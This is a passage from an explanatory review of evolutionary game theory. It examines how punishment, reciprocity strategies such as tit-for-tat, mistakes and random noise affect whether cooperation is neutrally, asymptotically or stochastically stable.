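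Placing players on a network can make all-defect unstable without making cooperation asymptotically stable. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) studies players who interact only with a fixed number of neighbours and whose payoffs only slightly affect whom they copy. With four neighbours, a multiplier of 3, a contribution of 1 and a punishing cost of 0.7, defectors always die out if the fine for each is above about 4.6. The remaining mix of cooperators and peer punishers is still neutral. With pool punishment and no second-order fines, a fine above 2.75 produces a cycle in which defectors replace cooperators, punishers replace defectors, and cooperators replace punishers.

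### Two populations in a snowdrift game

Another proposal changes what cooperators do instead of adding a bonus or a second-order fine. *Cooperation in the two-population snowdrift game with punishment enforced through different mechanisms* (Barreira da Silva Rocha, 2016) compares two ways to introduce punishment when members of one population meet only members of another. With payoffs scaled as in the earlier snowdrift game with punishers, a defector who meets a cooperator gains r and leaves the cooperator with 1 − r. Without punishment, one population ends up cooperating and the other defecting, and the initial shares determine which one cooperates.

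In the first design, punishers are a separate type. They cooperate, and they pay α to fine a defector β. If neither population has any defectors, the mix of cooperators and punishers in each can take any value, so the rest points form a plane instead of a line. With z₁ and z₂ for the shares of punishers, the eigenvalues are

0, 0, r − βz₁ and r − βz₂

The two zeros correspond to shifts in the mix within each population. Defectors die out near a state in the plane if both populations have more than r/β punishers.

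Barreira da Silva Rocha illustrates this with α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and r = 0.3, for which the threshold is 60%. When population 1 starts with 70% punishers and 10% defectors, and population 2 with 60% punishers and 15% defectors, the defectors disappear from both. In another run, population 1 starts with 79% punishers and only 1% defectors, and population 2 with 49% punishers and 10% defectors. Defectors take over population 1 because only members of population 2 can punish them.

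The paper relies on these simulations to confirm stability because the zero eigenvalues do not determine it. The centre-manifold argument for the cooperator–punisher edge also applies here and proves that the states above the threshold are neutrally stable.

The second design has no separate punishers. Every cooperator in population i punishes a defector with a fixed probability ρᵢ. The state in which everyone in both populations cooperates has the eigenvalues

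r − ρ₂β and r − ρ₁β

It is asymptotically stable if both probabilities are above r/β. The threshold is the same as before, but it now applies to how often cooperators punish instead of how many people are punishers.

The cost of punishing also matters, because a cooperator who meets a defector earns 1 − r − ρᵢα on average. Barreira da Silva Rocha distinguishes four cases.

| Punishment by population i | Fine outweighs the gain from defecting (ρᵢβ > r) | Cooperating with a defector still pays (ρᵢα < 1 − r) |
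|---|---|---|
| Efficient | yes | yes |
| Harsh | yes | no |
| Soft | no | yes |
| Inefficient | no | no |

If population 1 punishes more often than population 2, there are five possible outcomes.

| Population 1 | Population 2 | Where the populations end |
|---|---|---|
| efficient or harsh | efficient | both cooperate |
| harsh | harsh | both cooperate or both defect, depending on the start |
| harsh or inefficient | inefficient | both defect |
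| soft | soft | one cooperates and one defects, depending on the start |
| any except soft | soft | population 1 defects, population 2 cooperates |

In one set of calculations, α = 0.1, β = 0.5, ρ₁ = 0.41 and ρ₂ = 0.405. Both populations end up cooperating when r is below about 0.2. Between about 0.2 and 0.96, one cooperates and the other defects. Above about 0.96, both defect.

In the first row of the table, cooperators take over both populations from any start with both strategies present. The paper concludes that this is true whenever cooperators take over both populations, but in the second row the outcome depends on the initial shares of cooperators. In the paper's example of harsh punishment, with α = 0.4, β = 0.9, ρ₁ = 0.85, ρ₂ = 0.8 and r = 0.7, populations that start with 66% and 19% cooperators end in full defection, but they end in full cooperation if the first share is 67%.

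Barreira da Silva Rocha also simulated this example with two populations of 30,000 individuals, who compared payoffs with others in their own population and sometimes copied those who did better. Each run started between those two points, with 66.5% cooperators in one population and 19% in the other. Everyone ended up cooperating in 61 of 100 runs and defecting in the other 39.

### Bringing back the non-punishing cooperator

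Cooperation is asymptotically stable in the second design because the design leaves out the strategy that caused the neutrality, so the only alternative to a cooperator who sometimes punishes is a defector. If cooperators are removed from the punisher game, its all-punisher state is also asymptotically stable, with the single eigenvalue c − p = −1.5.

If cooperators who never punish enter the populations in Barreira da Silva Rocha's model after the defectors have gone, they earn 1, the same as everyone else. The two zero eigenvalues therefore return, and the states without defectors form a plane again. The condition for keeping defectors out becomes ρᵢzᵢ > r/β in both populations, where zᵢ is the share of population i that sometimes punishes.

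This condition can be very hard to meet. With β = 0.5, r = 0.2, ρ₁ = 0.41 and ρ₂ = 0.405, cooperation is asymptotically stable in the two-strategy game, but once non-punishing cooperators make up more than 1.2% of population 2, defectors can spread in population 1. Punishing less often than others is also neutral when everyone cooperates, because nobody punishes then. So if the probability of punishing can vary between individuals, it can drift below the threshold.

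*Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) uses a similar design in a public goods game. Each group picks some of its cooperators at random to punish defectors and share the cost. In a well-mixed population, full cooperation and full defection are both stable if the fine and the proportion of punishers are large enough.

They also find that on a square lattice, with a multiplier of 3.6 and half the cooperators punishing, cooperators take over if the duty to punish rotates at random. If some cooperators always punish and the others never do, the two types separate into clusters and defectors defeat both. Sharing the duty therefore helps only if no cooperator can permanently avoid it.

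A rota or an enforceable duty might get cooperators to punish. Without one, something else must link cooperating with punishing. The evidence for such a link is mixed. Okada and colleagues cite one experiment that found a correlation between the two and another that found none.

### Competition between groups

Competition between groups can favour punishment without changing payoffs within them. In simulations by Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson from 2003, individuals compete within groups, and groups also come into conflict with each other. The group with fewer defectors is more likely to win, and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. Cooney reports that in these simulations punishment and group conflict together sustained cooperation in cases where neither did so alone.

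The payoffs of the punisher game suggest why. In a group without punishers, competition between groups has to offset the defectors' payoff advantage of 1. Where punishers keep defectors down to 1%, it only has to offset the 0.002 that punishers lose relative to other cooperators. Boyd and colleagues found more cooperation when fines were larger and conflict was more frequent, and less when punishers lost more by punishing. Cooperation was harder to sustain when punishers lost a fixed amount, which does not shrink as defectors become rare.

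Cooney replaces the simulation with an equation for the distribution of groups. If groups contain only punishers and defectors, and one has a share z of punishers and the other a share u, the first wins with probability

1/2 + (z − u)/2

When groups also contain non-punishing cooperators, Cooney's numerical results are close to the predictions for two strategies. But if the chance of winning depends on average payoffs, raising the fine to an intermediate level can lower the long-run average payoff, which increases again only when the fine is high. A higher cost of punishing can increase the share of punishers while lowering the average payoff.

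Group competition doesn't remove the neutrality either. Two groups without defectors have equal average payoffs and are equally likely to win a conflict, even if one has 90% punishers and the other has none. Selection between groups favours punishers only after defectors have entered and spread in groups with too few punishers.

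## Do reciprocal strategies in repeated games have the same weakness?

Reciprocal strategies have this weakness only in part. In a repeated game, reciprocators can respond to a defection by refusing to cooperate in later rounds, without paying for a separate fine. When nobody defects, they earn the same as people who always cooperate, so their share of the population can drift, just as the share of punishers can. But a failed invasion by defectors raises the share of reciprocators, whereas it lowers the share of punishers.

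### Tit-for-tat as a punisher with a negative cost

Suppose two players play the donation game, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma with benefit b and cost c. After each round they play another with probability d, so they play 1/(1 − d) rounds on average. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* studies it alongside two unconditional strategies, always cooperate and always defect. The table uses b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9, and gives the expected total payoff divided by the expected number of rounds, which is ten.

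| Payoff to | meeting always cooperate | meeting always defect | meeting tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 | b − c = 2 |
| Always defect | b = 3 | 0 | b(1 − d) = 0.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | b − c = 2 | −c(1 − d) = −0.1 | b − c = 2 |

If x, y and z are the shares of always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat, the expected payoffs are

f_C = b(1 − y) − c

f_D = b(1 − y) − bdz

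f_T = b(1 − y) − c + cdy

These are the payoffs of the punisher game with a fine p = bd and a punishment cost k = −cd, which are 2.7 and −0.9 in the example. Retaliation works like a fine because a defector receives b from a tit-for-tat player only once. The cost of retaliating is negative because a player who stops cooperating no longer incurs c.

The results for the punisher game therefore carry over. All states without defectors are rest points, with eigenvalues 0 and c − bdz, and rare defectors die out when

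z > c/(bd)

which is 37% here. States above this threshold are neutrally stable. If the game is likely to end soon, the threshold rises, and when d is below c/b even a population that consists entirely of tit-for-tat players cannot keep defectors out.

### Invasions that strengthen reciprocity

With k negative, the formula for the punishers' loss in a failed invasion gives a gain for tit-for-tat. If defectors replace a share e of the population and then die out, the share of tit-for-tat rises by about

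cd·e·z(1 − z)/(bdz − c)

The next table compares this with the standard punisher game, for invasions of 1%.

| Share of punishers or tit-for-tat before the invasion | Change in punishers, in percentage points | Change in tit-for-tat, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.014 | +0.057 |
| 70% | −0.056 | +0.21 |
| 50% | −0.20 | +0.64 |

To describe this contrast, Torstensson calls an NSS "ascending" if, compared with each strategy that ties with it, it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. An NSS is "eroding" if one of the tied strategies has this advantage over it. Tit-for-tat is ascending in the three-strategy game, and punishing is eroding in the punisher game. Torstensson finds that steady immigration does not always move a population from an eroding strategy to an ascending one under the replicator dynamics, although a different rule for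 changing strategy does.

Tit-for-tat can also recover from invasions that succeed at first. Its share follows

dz/dt = zy[(b − c)dz − c(1 − d)]

so whenever there are defectors, it grows if z is above c(1 − d)/[(b − c)d], which is only 5.6%. Suppose that a few defectors enter a population with 20% tit-for-tat and 80% always cooperate. They spread to about 30% of the population at the expense of the unconditional cooperators. Tit-for-tat earns more than average throughout, and eventually it displaces the defectors. The population ends with about 69% tit-for-tat and no defectors. From 10% tit-for-tat, defectors reach 79% before they decline, and the population ends with 99% tit-for-tat.

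The states between 5.6% and 37% are still unstable, because a tiny invasion moves the population a long way. But the loss of cooperation is temporary, whereas in the punisher game it is permanent. If all starting points in the triangle are equally likely, about 89% of populations end in full cooperation, compared with 31% in the standard punisher game. All-defect remains asymptotically stable with these three strategies.

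Steady mutation also has a different effect. In the slow equation for movement along the edge, the term for new defectors is now positive and grows without limit as the population approaches the threshold. So a stable mix exists above the threshold whenever the newcomers include any defectors and mutation is rare enough. If the newcomers are a third of each type, the population settles at 64% tit-for-tat. If 95% of newcomers always cooperate, 5% always defect and none play tit-for-tat, it settles at about 38%, just above the threshold. The same inflow would eliminate punishers. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) also finds that mutation can help cooperation in the repeated donation game.

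Random drift is the remaining danger, because without defectors nothing opposes it. Starting from 70% of the population in a Moran process, tit-for-tat has a 48% chance of falling to 37% before it takes over, and a 32% chance of falling to 5.6%. If defectors arrive when tit-for-tat is between those two levels, it recovers after a period of defection. If they arrive only after it falls below 5.6%, cooperation collapses for good. Long periods without defectors are therefore dangerous for tit-for-tat, as they are for the norm in Axelrod's second game.

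### Why no strategy passes the ESS test

The three-strategy game leaves out most ways to play a repeated game. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed out in 1984 that tit-for-tat is not an ESS, since other strategies that never defect first do just as well among tit-for-tat players. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that the problem affects every pure strategy, that is, any strategy that prescribes a definite move after each history of play.

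Two other strategies show how this weakness affects tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Against a suspicious partner, a tit-for-tat player retaliates in the second round, and the two then take turns defecting. The tit-for-tat player earns 0.89 per round on average. A tit-for-two-tats player ignores the first defection, keeps cooperating, and earns 1.7. So if both strategies enter a tit-for-tat population together, tit-for-two-tats earns more than tit-for-tat.

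The general argument uses the same idea. For any pure strategy S, there is a first move that S never makes. After a partner makes that move, S either cooperates or defects.

1. If S cooperates, some partners would behave the same way later whatever the reply. Against them, a mutant who defects instead saves c.
2. If S defects, some partners would have cooperated for ever after a cooperative reply, but now defect for ever. Against them, a mutant who cooperates instead does better, provided that the game is likely enough to continue.

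In either case, the mutant plays like S when it meets S, so the two earn the same payoff. If the population also contains the right third strategy, the mutant earns more than S. No single reply to the unexpected move is best against every partner, because partners that make the same move can play differently afterward.

*Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Farrell and Ware, 1989) extended the result to finite mixtures of pure strategies. When finitely many pure strategies play one another, some sequences of moves never occur, so a mutant can differ from all of them in how it would respond to those sequences without changing the moves actually played. Jeffrey Lorberbaum covered the remaining strategies in 1994.

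### What kind of stability is possible?

Boyd and Lorberbaum used a demanding definition of stability, so these results are less damaging to tit-for-tat than they sound. *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* (Kuhn 2025) compares their definition with the alternatives. Boyd and Lorberbaum's definition requires a strategy to survive any sufficiently small mixture of invaders under every rule by which more successful strategies spread, whereas the NSS condition requires survival only under the replicator dynamics.

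Suppose tit-for-two-tats and suspicious tit-for-tat each make up 1% of a population that otherwise plays tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats earns about 0.008 more than tit-for-tat, but suspicious players earn far less than either and soon disappear. By then, the ratio of tit-for-two-tats to tit-for-tat has risen by less than 1%. If everyone instead switched immediately to the strategy with the highest payoff, tit-for-two-tats would take over.

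Kuhn reports that no strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies the ESS condition or Boyd and Lorberbaum's condition, but that some strategies at every level of cooperation from 0% to 100% satisfy the NSS condition. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak showed in 1995 that infinitely many strategies satisfy the NSS condition.

Tit-for-tat is neutrally stable when d is above c/b. Anyone who ever defects against a tit-for-tat player then earns less than b − c per round, so a mutant that does as well against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does against itself must always cooperate with it. The tit-for-tat player therefore earns b − c against the mutant. Two mutants who meet cannot average more than b − c each, the payoff from constant mutual cooperation, so tit-for-tat never does worse against the mutants than they do against each other.

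Always defect is also neutrally stable, but Bendor and Swistak (1997) show in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* that some neutrally stable strategies are more robust than others. The minimum share of the population that a strategy needs to stabilise is lowest for strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate, rises as strategies become less efficient, and is highest for pure defection.

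In the three-strategy game, for example, tit-for-tat cannot lose ground to defectors once its share is above 5.6%, while always defect needs a share above 94.4% to be safe. This is because tit-for-tat players give each other the full benefit of cooperation and lose only one round to each defector, while defectors gain nothing from each other. Bendor and Swistak also allow for other invaders, so their theorem can require higher shares than these.

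In a later paper, *The Evolution of Norms*, Bendor and Swistak (2001) prove that retaliation between two partners is not enough to make a strategy stable under every rule of selection. The strategy must also punish people for how they treat third parties. In the example above, when a tit-for-two-tats player overlooks a defection, nobody except the suspicious player is affected. If the whole group punished that leniency, it would no longer be an advantage.

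Like Boyd and Richerson's moralistic punishment, this can support wasteful norms, although Bendor and Swistak find that efficient norms are more stable. The ties also remain when everybody follows the norm.

### Ways out of every equilibrium

If two strategies tie but both resist all others, drift between them is harmless. Van Veelen (2010), in *But Some Neutrally Stable Strategies are More Neutrally Stable than Others*, separates this case from the dangerous one in which a neutral mutant lets in another mutant that earns more. The published version, *Robustness against indirect invasions*, calls a strategy robust if no sequence of neutral mutants, however long, can let in a mutant that earns more.

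A robust strategy and all the mutants that drift can reach from it form a minimal evolutionarily stable set (ES set). Narang and Shaiju set out the proof in *Robustness Against Indirect Invasions in Asymmetric Games*, in a form that also covers games with different roles. Ties of this kind are mutual, so every strategy that drift can reach is itself robust. A mutant outside the set cannot tie with a member, or it would belong to the set, and it cannot do better than a member, because that would be an indirect invasion. It must therefore do worse, as the definition of an ES set requires.

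Tit-for-tat is not robust, since always cooperate ties with it and always defect does better than always cooperate. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no robust strategy if the game is likely enough to continue. The proof relies on removing the reaction that protects an equilibrium, a change nobody can see as long as everyone behaves as expected.

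- If players cooperate with each other, a threat of retaliation must be deterring defection. A neutral mutant omits the threat, and once it is common enough, a second mutant can defect.
- If players always defect, a neutral mutant responds to an unexpected act of cooperation by cooperating. Once it is common enough, a second mutant can profit by cooperating first.

In García and van Veelen (2018), *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, the example of the second kind starts with suspicious tit-for-tat, which can drift into a population of defectors because it always defects against them. The second mutant cooperates twice and then copies its partner. With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9, it earns 1.7 from a suspicious player and −0.19 from a defector, while defectors earn nothing from each other. It can therefore spread once about 10% of the population plays suspicious tit-for-tat.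 Among 100 individuals, the descendants of a single suspicious player have roughly a 1 in 10 chance of reaching that share by drift. In a tit-for-tat population, the descendants of a single unconditional cooperator have to reach 63%, and their chance is about 1 in 60.

These odds cover only two paths, and the theorem does not give the probability that mutation produces the right strategies. García and van Veelen therefore also ran simulations, with payoffs equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1, a d of 0.75, and one mutation per 10,000 offspring. They represented each strategy as a finite automaton, a machine whose current state determines its move and whose next state depends on the partner's move. Mutations could add or delete states and change moves or transitions, with no fixed limit on the number of states.

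The populations alternated between cooperation and defection. In large populations, nearly all the common strategies were Nash equilibria, as the theory predicts. García and van Veelen traced how the population left each equilibrium and found that indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of departures in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. In smaller populations, mutants with lower payoffs more often took over by chance.

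Earlier simulations were often too short to show this. Axelrod's 1987 study of the repeated game used 20 individuals for 50 to 150 generations, and David Fogel's 1993 study used 100 individuals, mostly for 200 generations. Strategies like tit-for-tat emerged in both. Axelrod also saw some collapses, but Fogel's runs were too short to establish whether cooperation would last. Kristian Lindgren's 1991 runs, which lasted up to 90,000 generations, showed repeated cycles.

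García and van Veelen conclude that more intelligent strategies cannot avoid these cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise than on how intelligent they are. The first point follows from the theorem, which applies to strategies of any sophistication. But the theorem does not determine how long each equilibrium lasts, and sophistication could affect that.

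Constant change does not imply a low level of cooperation. *In and out of equilibrium* (2010) finds paths towards both more and less cooperation, and argues that populations will on average be somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, by contrast, finds that defection is substantially more frequent than cooperation, but that a small amount of assortment, the tendency to meet others of one's own type, favours cooperation.

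A small amount of assortment can be enough to make all-defect unstable. Suppose that a fraction r of meetings is between players of the same type and the rest are random. Rare tit-for-tat players among defectors then earn r(b − c) − (1 − r)c(1 − d). With the values above, this is positive when r exceeds 4.8%, and tit-for-tat can then invade. If r is 10%, the share of tit-for-tat needed to keep defectors out also falls, from 37% to 29%. Assortment does not remove the neutrality between tit-for-tat and always cooperate.

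It disappears if complex strategies are costly. Unlike always cooperate, tit-for-tat requires a player to remember the last move. A small cost of memory therefore acts like the fixed cost of keeping watch in the punisher game, and unconditional cooperators gradually replace tit-for-tat. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) finds that always defect is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy. But if the costs are small enough, nearly neutral mutants can still lead a population out of full defection.

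Recent work applies the same test when players can also end a partnership. *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025) notes that strategies that leave more often can be overrepresented in the pool of players looking for a partner. One therefore has to calculate the mix of strategies in that pool before comparing the payoffs of residents and mutants.

The base game matters as well. Ramazi and Cao (2019), in *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*, study tit-for-tat, suspicious tit-for-tat and the two unconditional strategies in games with a fixed number of rounds. They prove that every path converges to a rest point, and that always cooperate survives from some starting states whatever the payoffs. The states with only tit-for-tat and always cooperate again form a line, but suspicious players can make it much less stable. In ten rounds of the snowdrift game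 with b = 2 and c = 1, a suspicious player earns 15 against tit-for-tat and 15.5 against always cooperate, while the residents earn 15 against each other. Suspicious players can therefore spread if there are any unconditional cooperators.

### Mistakes that break the ties

The impossibility results depend on situations that never arise. If players sometimes defect by accident, every situation arises occasionally, and strategies that respond differently no longer earn exactly the same payoff. Boyd (1989) shows in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

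Tit-for-tat does not meet this condition. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. With the values above, the player who retaliates has an expected total of 11.1 from that point on, compared with 20 for forgiving the mistake. Mistakes therefore break the tie between tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation in favor of unconditional cooperation. If players who mean to cooperate defect in one move out of a thousand, unconditional cooperators reduce the share of tit-for-tat from 70% to the 37% threshold in about 180 units of time, even without any invasions.

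A modified version called contrite tit-for-tat avoids this problem. A player who defects by mistake cooperates in the next round and accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn. The table gives a player's expected total payoff from each situation onwards when the partner follows the same rule and further mistakes are very rare.

| Situation | Following the rule | Departing from it once |
|---|---|---|
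| Neither has made a mistake | 20 | 18.3 |
| The player has defected by mistake | 17 | 15.3 |
| The partner has defected by mistake | 21 | 20 |
| Both have defected by mistake | 20 | 18.3 |

When d is above c/b, following the rule is strictly better in every situation, so a population of contrite players resists both defectors and unconditional cooperators. But the advantage over unconditional cooperators is only cd times the rate of mistakes. If one move in a thousand goes wrong, a small group of unconditional cooperators takes about 2,600 units of time to shrink to a tenth of its size.

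Win-stay, lose-shift removes unconditional cooperators much faster. It repeats its last move if that move brought a high payoff and switches otherwise. When two players use it and one makes a mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. But against an unconditional cooperator, after a mistake it keeps defecting until another mistake or the end of the game, because defecting keeps bringing a high payoff. The same group of unconditional cooperators would shrink to a tenth of its size in about 46 time units. With rare mistakes, win-stay, lose-shift passes Boyd's test when d is above c/(b − c), which is 50% here.

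One limit of this remedy is that mistakes also make defection more stable. Always defect passes the same test, since defecting is the best response to it after any history. A suspicious tit-for-tat player who answers accidental cooperation with cooperation now earns slightly less than the defectors, which makes it harder for a population to leave defection through that strategy.

The order of moves also matters. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* considers strategies that depend only on the previous round. When players move at the same time, win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if cooperation is valuable enough and mistakes are rare enough. When players take turns, every stable cooperative strategy must cooperate with a particular probability after mutual defection. These strategies are Nash equilibria, but none is evolutionarily stable.

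Contrition also requires both players to know who made the mistake. If each player sometimes misperceives the other's moves without the other knowing, they may disagree about who owes cooperation to whom. Economists often handle this with belief-free equilibria, in which a player's best response does not depend on what the partner has seen. Heller (2017) shows that these equilibria are essentially never evolutionarily stable.

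A stable state in a small model may also depend on which strategies the model omits. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* models players who make mistakes and finds a cooperative mixture of strategies that remains stable when mutation is added to the replicator equation. The paper attributes this asymptotic stability partly to its restricted set of strategies.

Even when mistakes break every tie, some of the payoff differences are tiny. A mutant that departs from the resident strategy only after three mistakes in a row loses an amount proportional to the cube of the mistake rate. If 1% of moves are mistakes, the loss is about a millionth of the payoff at stake. In a population of a thousand, chance easily outweighs this difference, so such mutants can still spread by drift and make it possible for other mutants to invade.

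## Is asymptotic stability the right test for lasting cooperation?

Asymptotic stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation to last. A neutrally stable population can keep cooperating for longer than anyone will observe it, and cooperation in an asymptotically stable population can collapse after a moderate shock. There is still one good argument for requiring asymptotic stability, and there are two good arguments against it.

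### Recovery, behaviour or noise

The argument for requiring asymptotic stability is that shocks recur. Suppose small shocks keep pushing the mix of cooperators and punishers in one direction at an average rate s. If selection removes deviations at a rate λ, the deviation levels off at about s/λ. If λ is zero, as under neutral stability, the deviation after time t is st, which grows without limit. A neutrally stable population will therefore eventually reach the punisher threshold unless the shocks cancel out.

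The restoring force can be very weak. Suppose a standard punisher game has 70% punishers, and an invasion of 1% defectors occurs every 100 units of time. A bonus of 0.00003 for punishers is enough to offset these invasions.

This number also counts against the test. Nobody could measure a payoff difference of 0.00003, and without it the population would still cooperate for about 24,000 units of time. Cooperation is what matters to a community, and the mix of types does not affect members' payoffs until it reaches the threshold.

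Erosion may also take longer than the community lasts. If a village of 100 people gained one new defector a year, the share of punishers would take about 240 years to fall from 70% to the threshold. Random drift takes 27 generations on average to bring that share to either the threshold or 100%. This is 27 years if each person copies somebody about once a year, but nearly 700 years if people adopt their norms once per 25-year generation.

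Another view is that knowing whether an equilibrium is neutrally or asymptotically stable is not enough to tell whether cooperation will last, because the outcome depends on the disturbances. Binmore and Samuelson argue this for connected sets of equilibria in general, and the punisher game supports them, since the same even inflow of strategies destroys cooperation when the fine is 2.5 but preserves it when the fine is 5. This approach is difficult to apply because it requires knowing which strategies newcomers bring and which mistakes people make, and both are hard to observe.

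Part of the disagreement is about time. *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) distinguishes four periods. In the short run a population hardly moves, and in the medium run it begins to respond to payoffs. In the long run it may reach an equilibrium that depends on where it started. In the ultralong run, random shocks move it between basins of attraction so many times that its starting point no longer matters. Asymptotic stability concerns the long run. We can't infer from it how often a population will be in a given state in the ultralong run, or whether a community will last long enough for that to matter.

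### What an asymptotically stable state may lack

Asymptotic stability guarantees recovery only from small enough disturbances. Suppose the fine in the punisher game is 1.1, barely more than the cost of cooperating, and punishers receive a bonus of 0.01. The all-punisher state is asymptotically stable, but the population does not return to it after an invasion of 9% defectors. With the standard fine and no bonus, a population with 60% punishers is only neutrally stable, yet it recovers full cooperation after any invasion of up to 26%.

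One could compare basins of attraction instead. In the standard game, 31% of possible starting populations end in full cooperation, so this is the probability of ending there after a shock that makes every mix of strategies equally likely. Most shocks are smaller, so the distance from the usual state to the edge of the basin is more informative. For example, a population with 41% punishers is in the same basin as one with 100%, but much closer to the edge.

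A state is also stable only against the strategies in the model. For example, adding lenient punishers can undermine the stability of a population that punishes non-punishers. But Sethi and Somanathan report that their conclusions still hold when they add defectors who punish other defectors, players who punish only cooperators, and players who punish everyone. They also allow enforcers to miss some defections, provided that the chance of detection is high enough.

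In the punisher game, universal defection is asymptotically stable for every fine, while no cooperative state is. Anyone who used asymptotic stability alone to predict behaviour would always predict defection, even when the fine is so high that most starting populations end in cooperation.

Conversely, cooperation can last without settling at a single state. *Norms as a solution to the tragedy of the commons* models norms together with the stock of a shared resource, and finds that the resource can persist either at asymptotically stable points or in an asymptotically stable cycle.

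### Stochastic stability

Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, introduced stochastic stability for populations subject to random shocks that never stop. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run fraction of time the population spends there does not approach zero as the shocks become vanishingly small. Foster and Young showed that this is different from being an ESS or an attractor.

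The most common version, which Sandholm credits to Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993), assumes that people usually switch to the strategy with the highest current payoff but occasionally choose at random. The population can therefore eventually get from any state to any other. It stays near one stable state for a long time, until enough people happen to make mistakes at the same time, and then moves quickly to another. Where it spends most of its time depends on which of these rare moves is more likely.

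In the punisher game without non-punishing cooperators, each of 100 people either punishes or defects. With the standard values, the all-punisher and all-defector states are both asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics, and punishing has a higher payoff than defecting when punishers make up more than 44.4% of the population. In this example, each person reconsiders once per unit of time on average, choosing the better strategy with probability 95% and the worse one with probability 5%.

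1. To leave all-defect, the population needs 45 people who punish by mistake at the same time.
2. To leave all-punish, it needs 56 people who defect by mistake at the same time.
3. Each additional mistake makes a move about 0.95/0.05 = 19 times less likely, and leaving all-punish requires 11 more of them.

The population therefore spends about 19¹¹ (roughly 10¹⁴) times as long near all-punish as near all-defect. The ratio grows without limit as mistakes become rarer, so only all-punish is stochastically stable.

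Sandholm shows that when payoffs are linear in the shares, as they are here, a broad class of noisy rules leads to the same state, the one whose strategy is best over the larger range of populations. When payoffs are not linear, the state can depend on how likely different mistakes are. In one of Sandholm's examples, 100 people hunt hare for a certain payoff of 2 or stag for a payoff of 7x², where x is the share who hunt stag. If all mistakes are equally likely, nearly everyone hunts hare almost all the time. If mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, everyone hunts stag almost all the time, because leaving that state requires mistakes that lose more payoff than leaving the all-hare state does.

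Adding non-punishing cooperators to the example reverses the result. Suppose people who are indifferent between two strategies keep the one they have. If a punisher in a population without defectors stops punishing by mistake, they have no reason to start again. About 60 such mistakes, spread over any length of time, bring the population from all punishers to the threshold. The population still leaves all-defect only if about 40 people switch to punishing by mistake at the same time. When mistakes are rare, a series of single mistakes is far more likely than 40 at once, so all-defect is now the only stochastically stable state.

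A bonus of 0.01 makes all-punish asymptotically stable, but it doesn't restore the earlier result. When more than 5% of the population defects, cooperating without punishing earns the highest payoff. Six simultaneous defectors can therefore move the population out of all-punish, if many punishers reconsider before the defectors do and the number of punishers falls below the threshold. The bonus has to exceed about 0.08 before all-punish becomes harder to leave than all-defect. Below that, the population spends almost no time in all-punish, even though it is asymptotically stable.

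Taking noise to zero can also mislead. Sandholm gives a game whose only stable equilibrium is a mixture of two strategies, in proportions one third and two thirds. With 100 people and frequent mutation, the population stays near a mixture. With a mutation parameter of 10⁻⁷, it spends 83% of its time in a state where everyone uses the same strategy, because once chance removes the other strategy, only a mutation can bring it back. Sandholm considers large populations with appreciable noise more relevant in economics, but finds the choice less clear in biology.

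### How long the population has to wait

In the example with punishers and defectors, a population of 100 that starts with everyone defecting takes about 2 × 10²⁹ units of time on average to reach 45 punishers. Even if everyone reconsidered once a second, this would be far longer than the age of the universe. With ten people, reaching the necessary five punishers takes about 3,800 units. Stochastic stability may therefore describe what happens in a small group, but the outcome in a larger one depends on where it starts.

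Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that play depends largely on history in large populations where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If people interact only with a few neighbours, evolutionary forces can determine the outcome within a reasonable time. Ellison found that when people are arranged in a ring and interact with those on either side, the expected wait for this has an upper limit that does not depend on population size.

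The example with punishers and defectors shows why. Someone on the ring between a punisher and a defector earns −0.1 by punishing and −0.25 by defecting. So if two adjacent people punish by mistake, each does better by continuing, and the person on either side of them does better by starting. Punishing then spreads round the ring, however many people are on it. But if people can also cooperate without punishing, someone between a punisher and a defector earns 0 by doing so, which is more than they would earn by punishing, so punishing stops spreading.

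Noise in learning can also shorten the wait. In Binmore and Samuelson's 1994 model, people give up a strategy when their payoff, which is partly random, falls below their aspiration level, and then usually copy someone chosen at random. One mutation is enough to introduce a new strategy, and mistakes in learning can then spread it. This noise can also change which equilibrium the population selects.

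In *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, Weidenholzer (2010) lists three drawbacks of models in which everyone meets everyone: the long wait in large populations, the prediction's dependence on how mistakes occur, which Bergin and Lipman showed, and the fact that adding strategies nobody would sensibly use can change the prediction, which Kim and Wong showed. Stochastic stability therefore shares one weakness with asymptotic stability, because both depend on which strategies the model includes.

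### Does the answer depend on how people learn?

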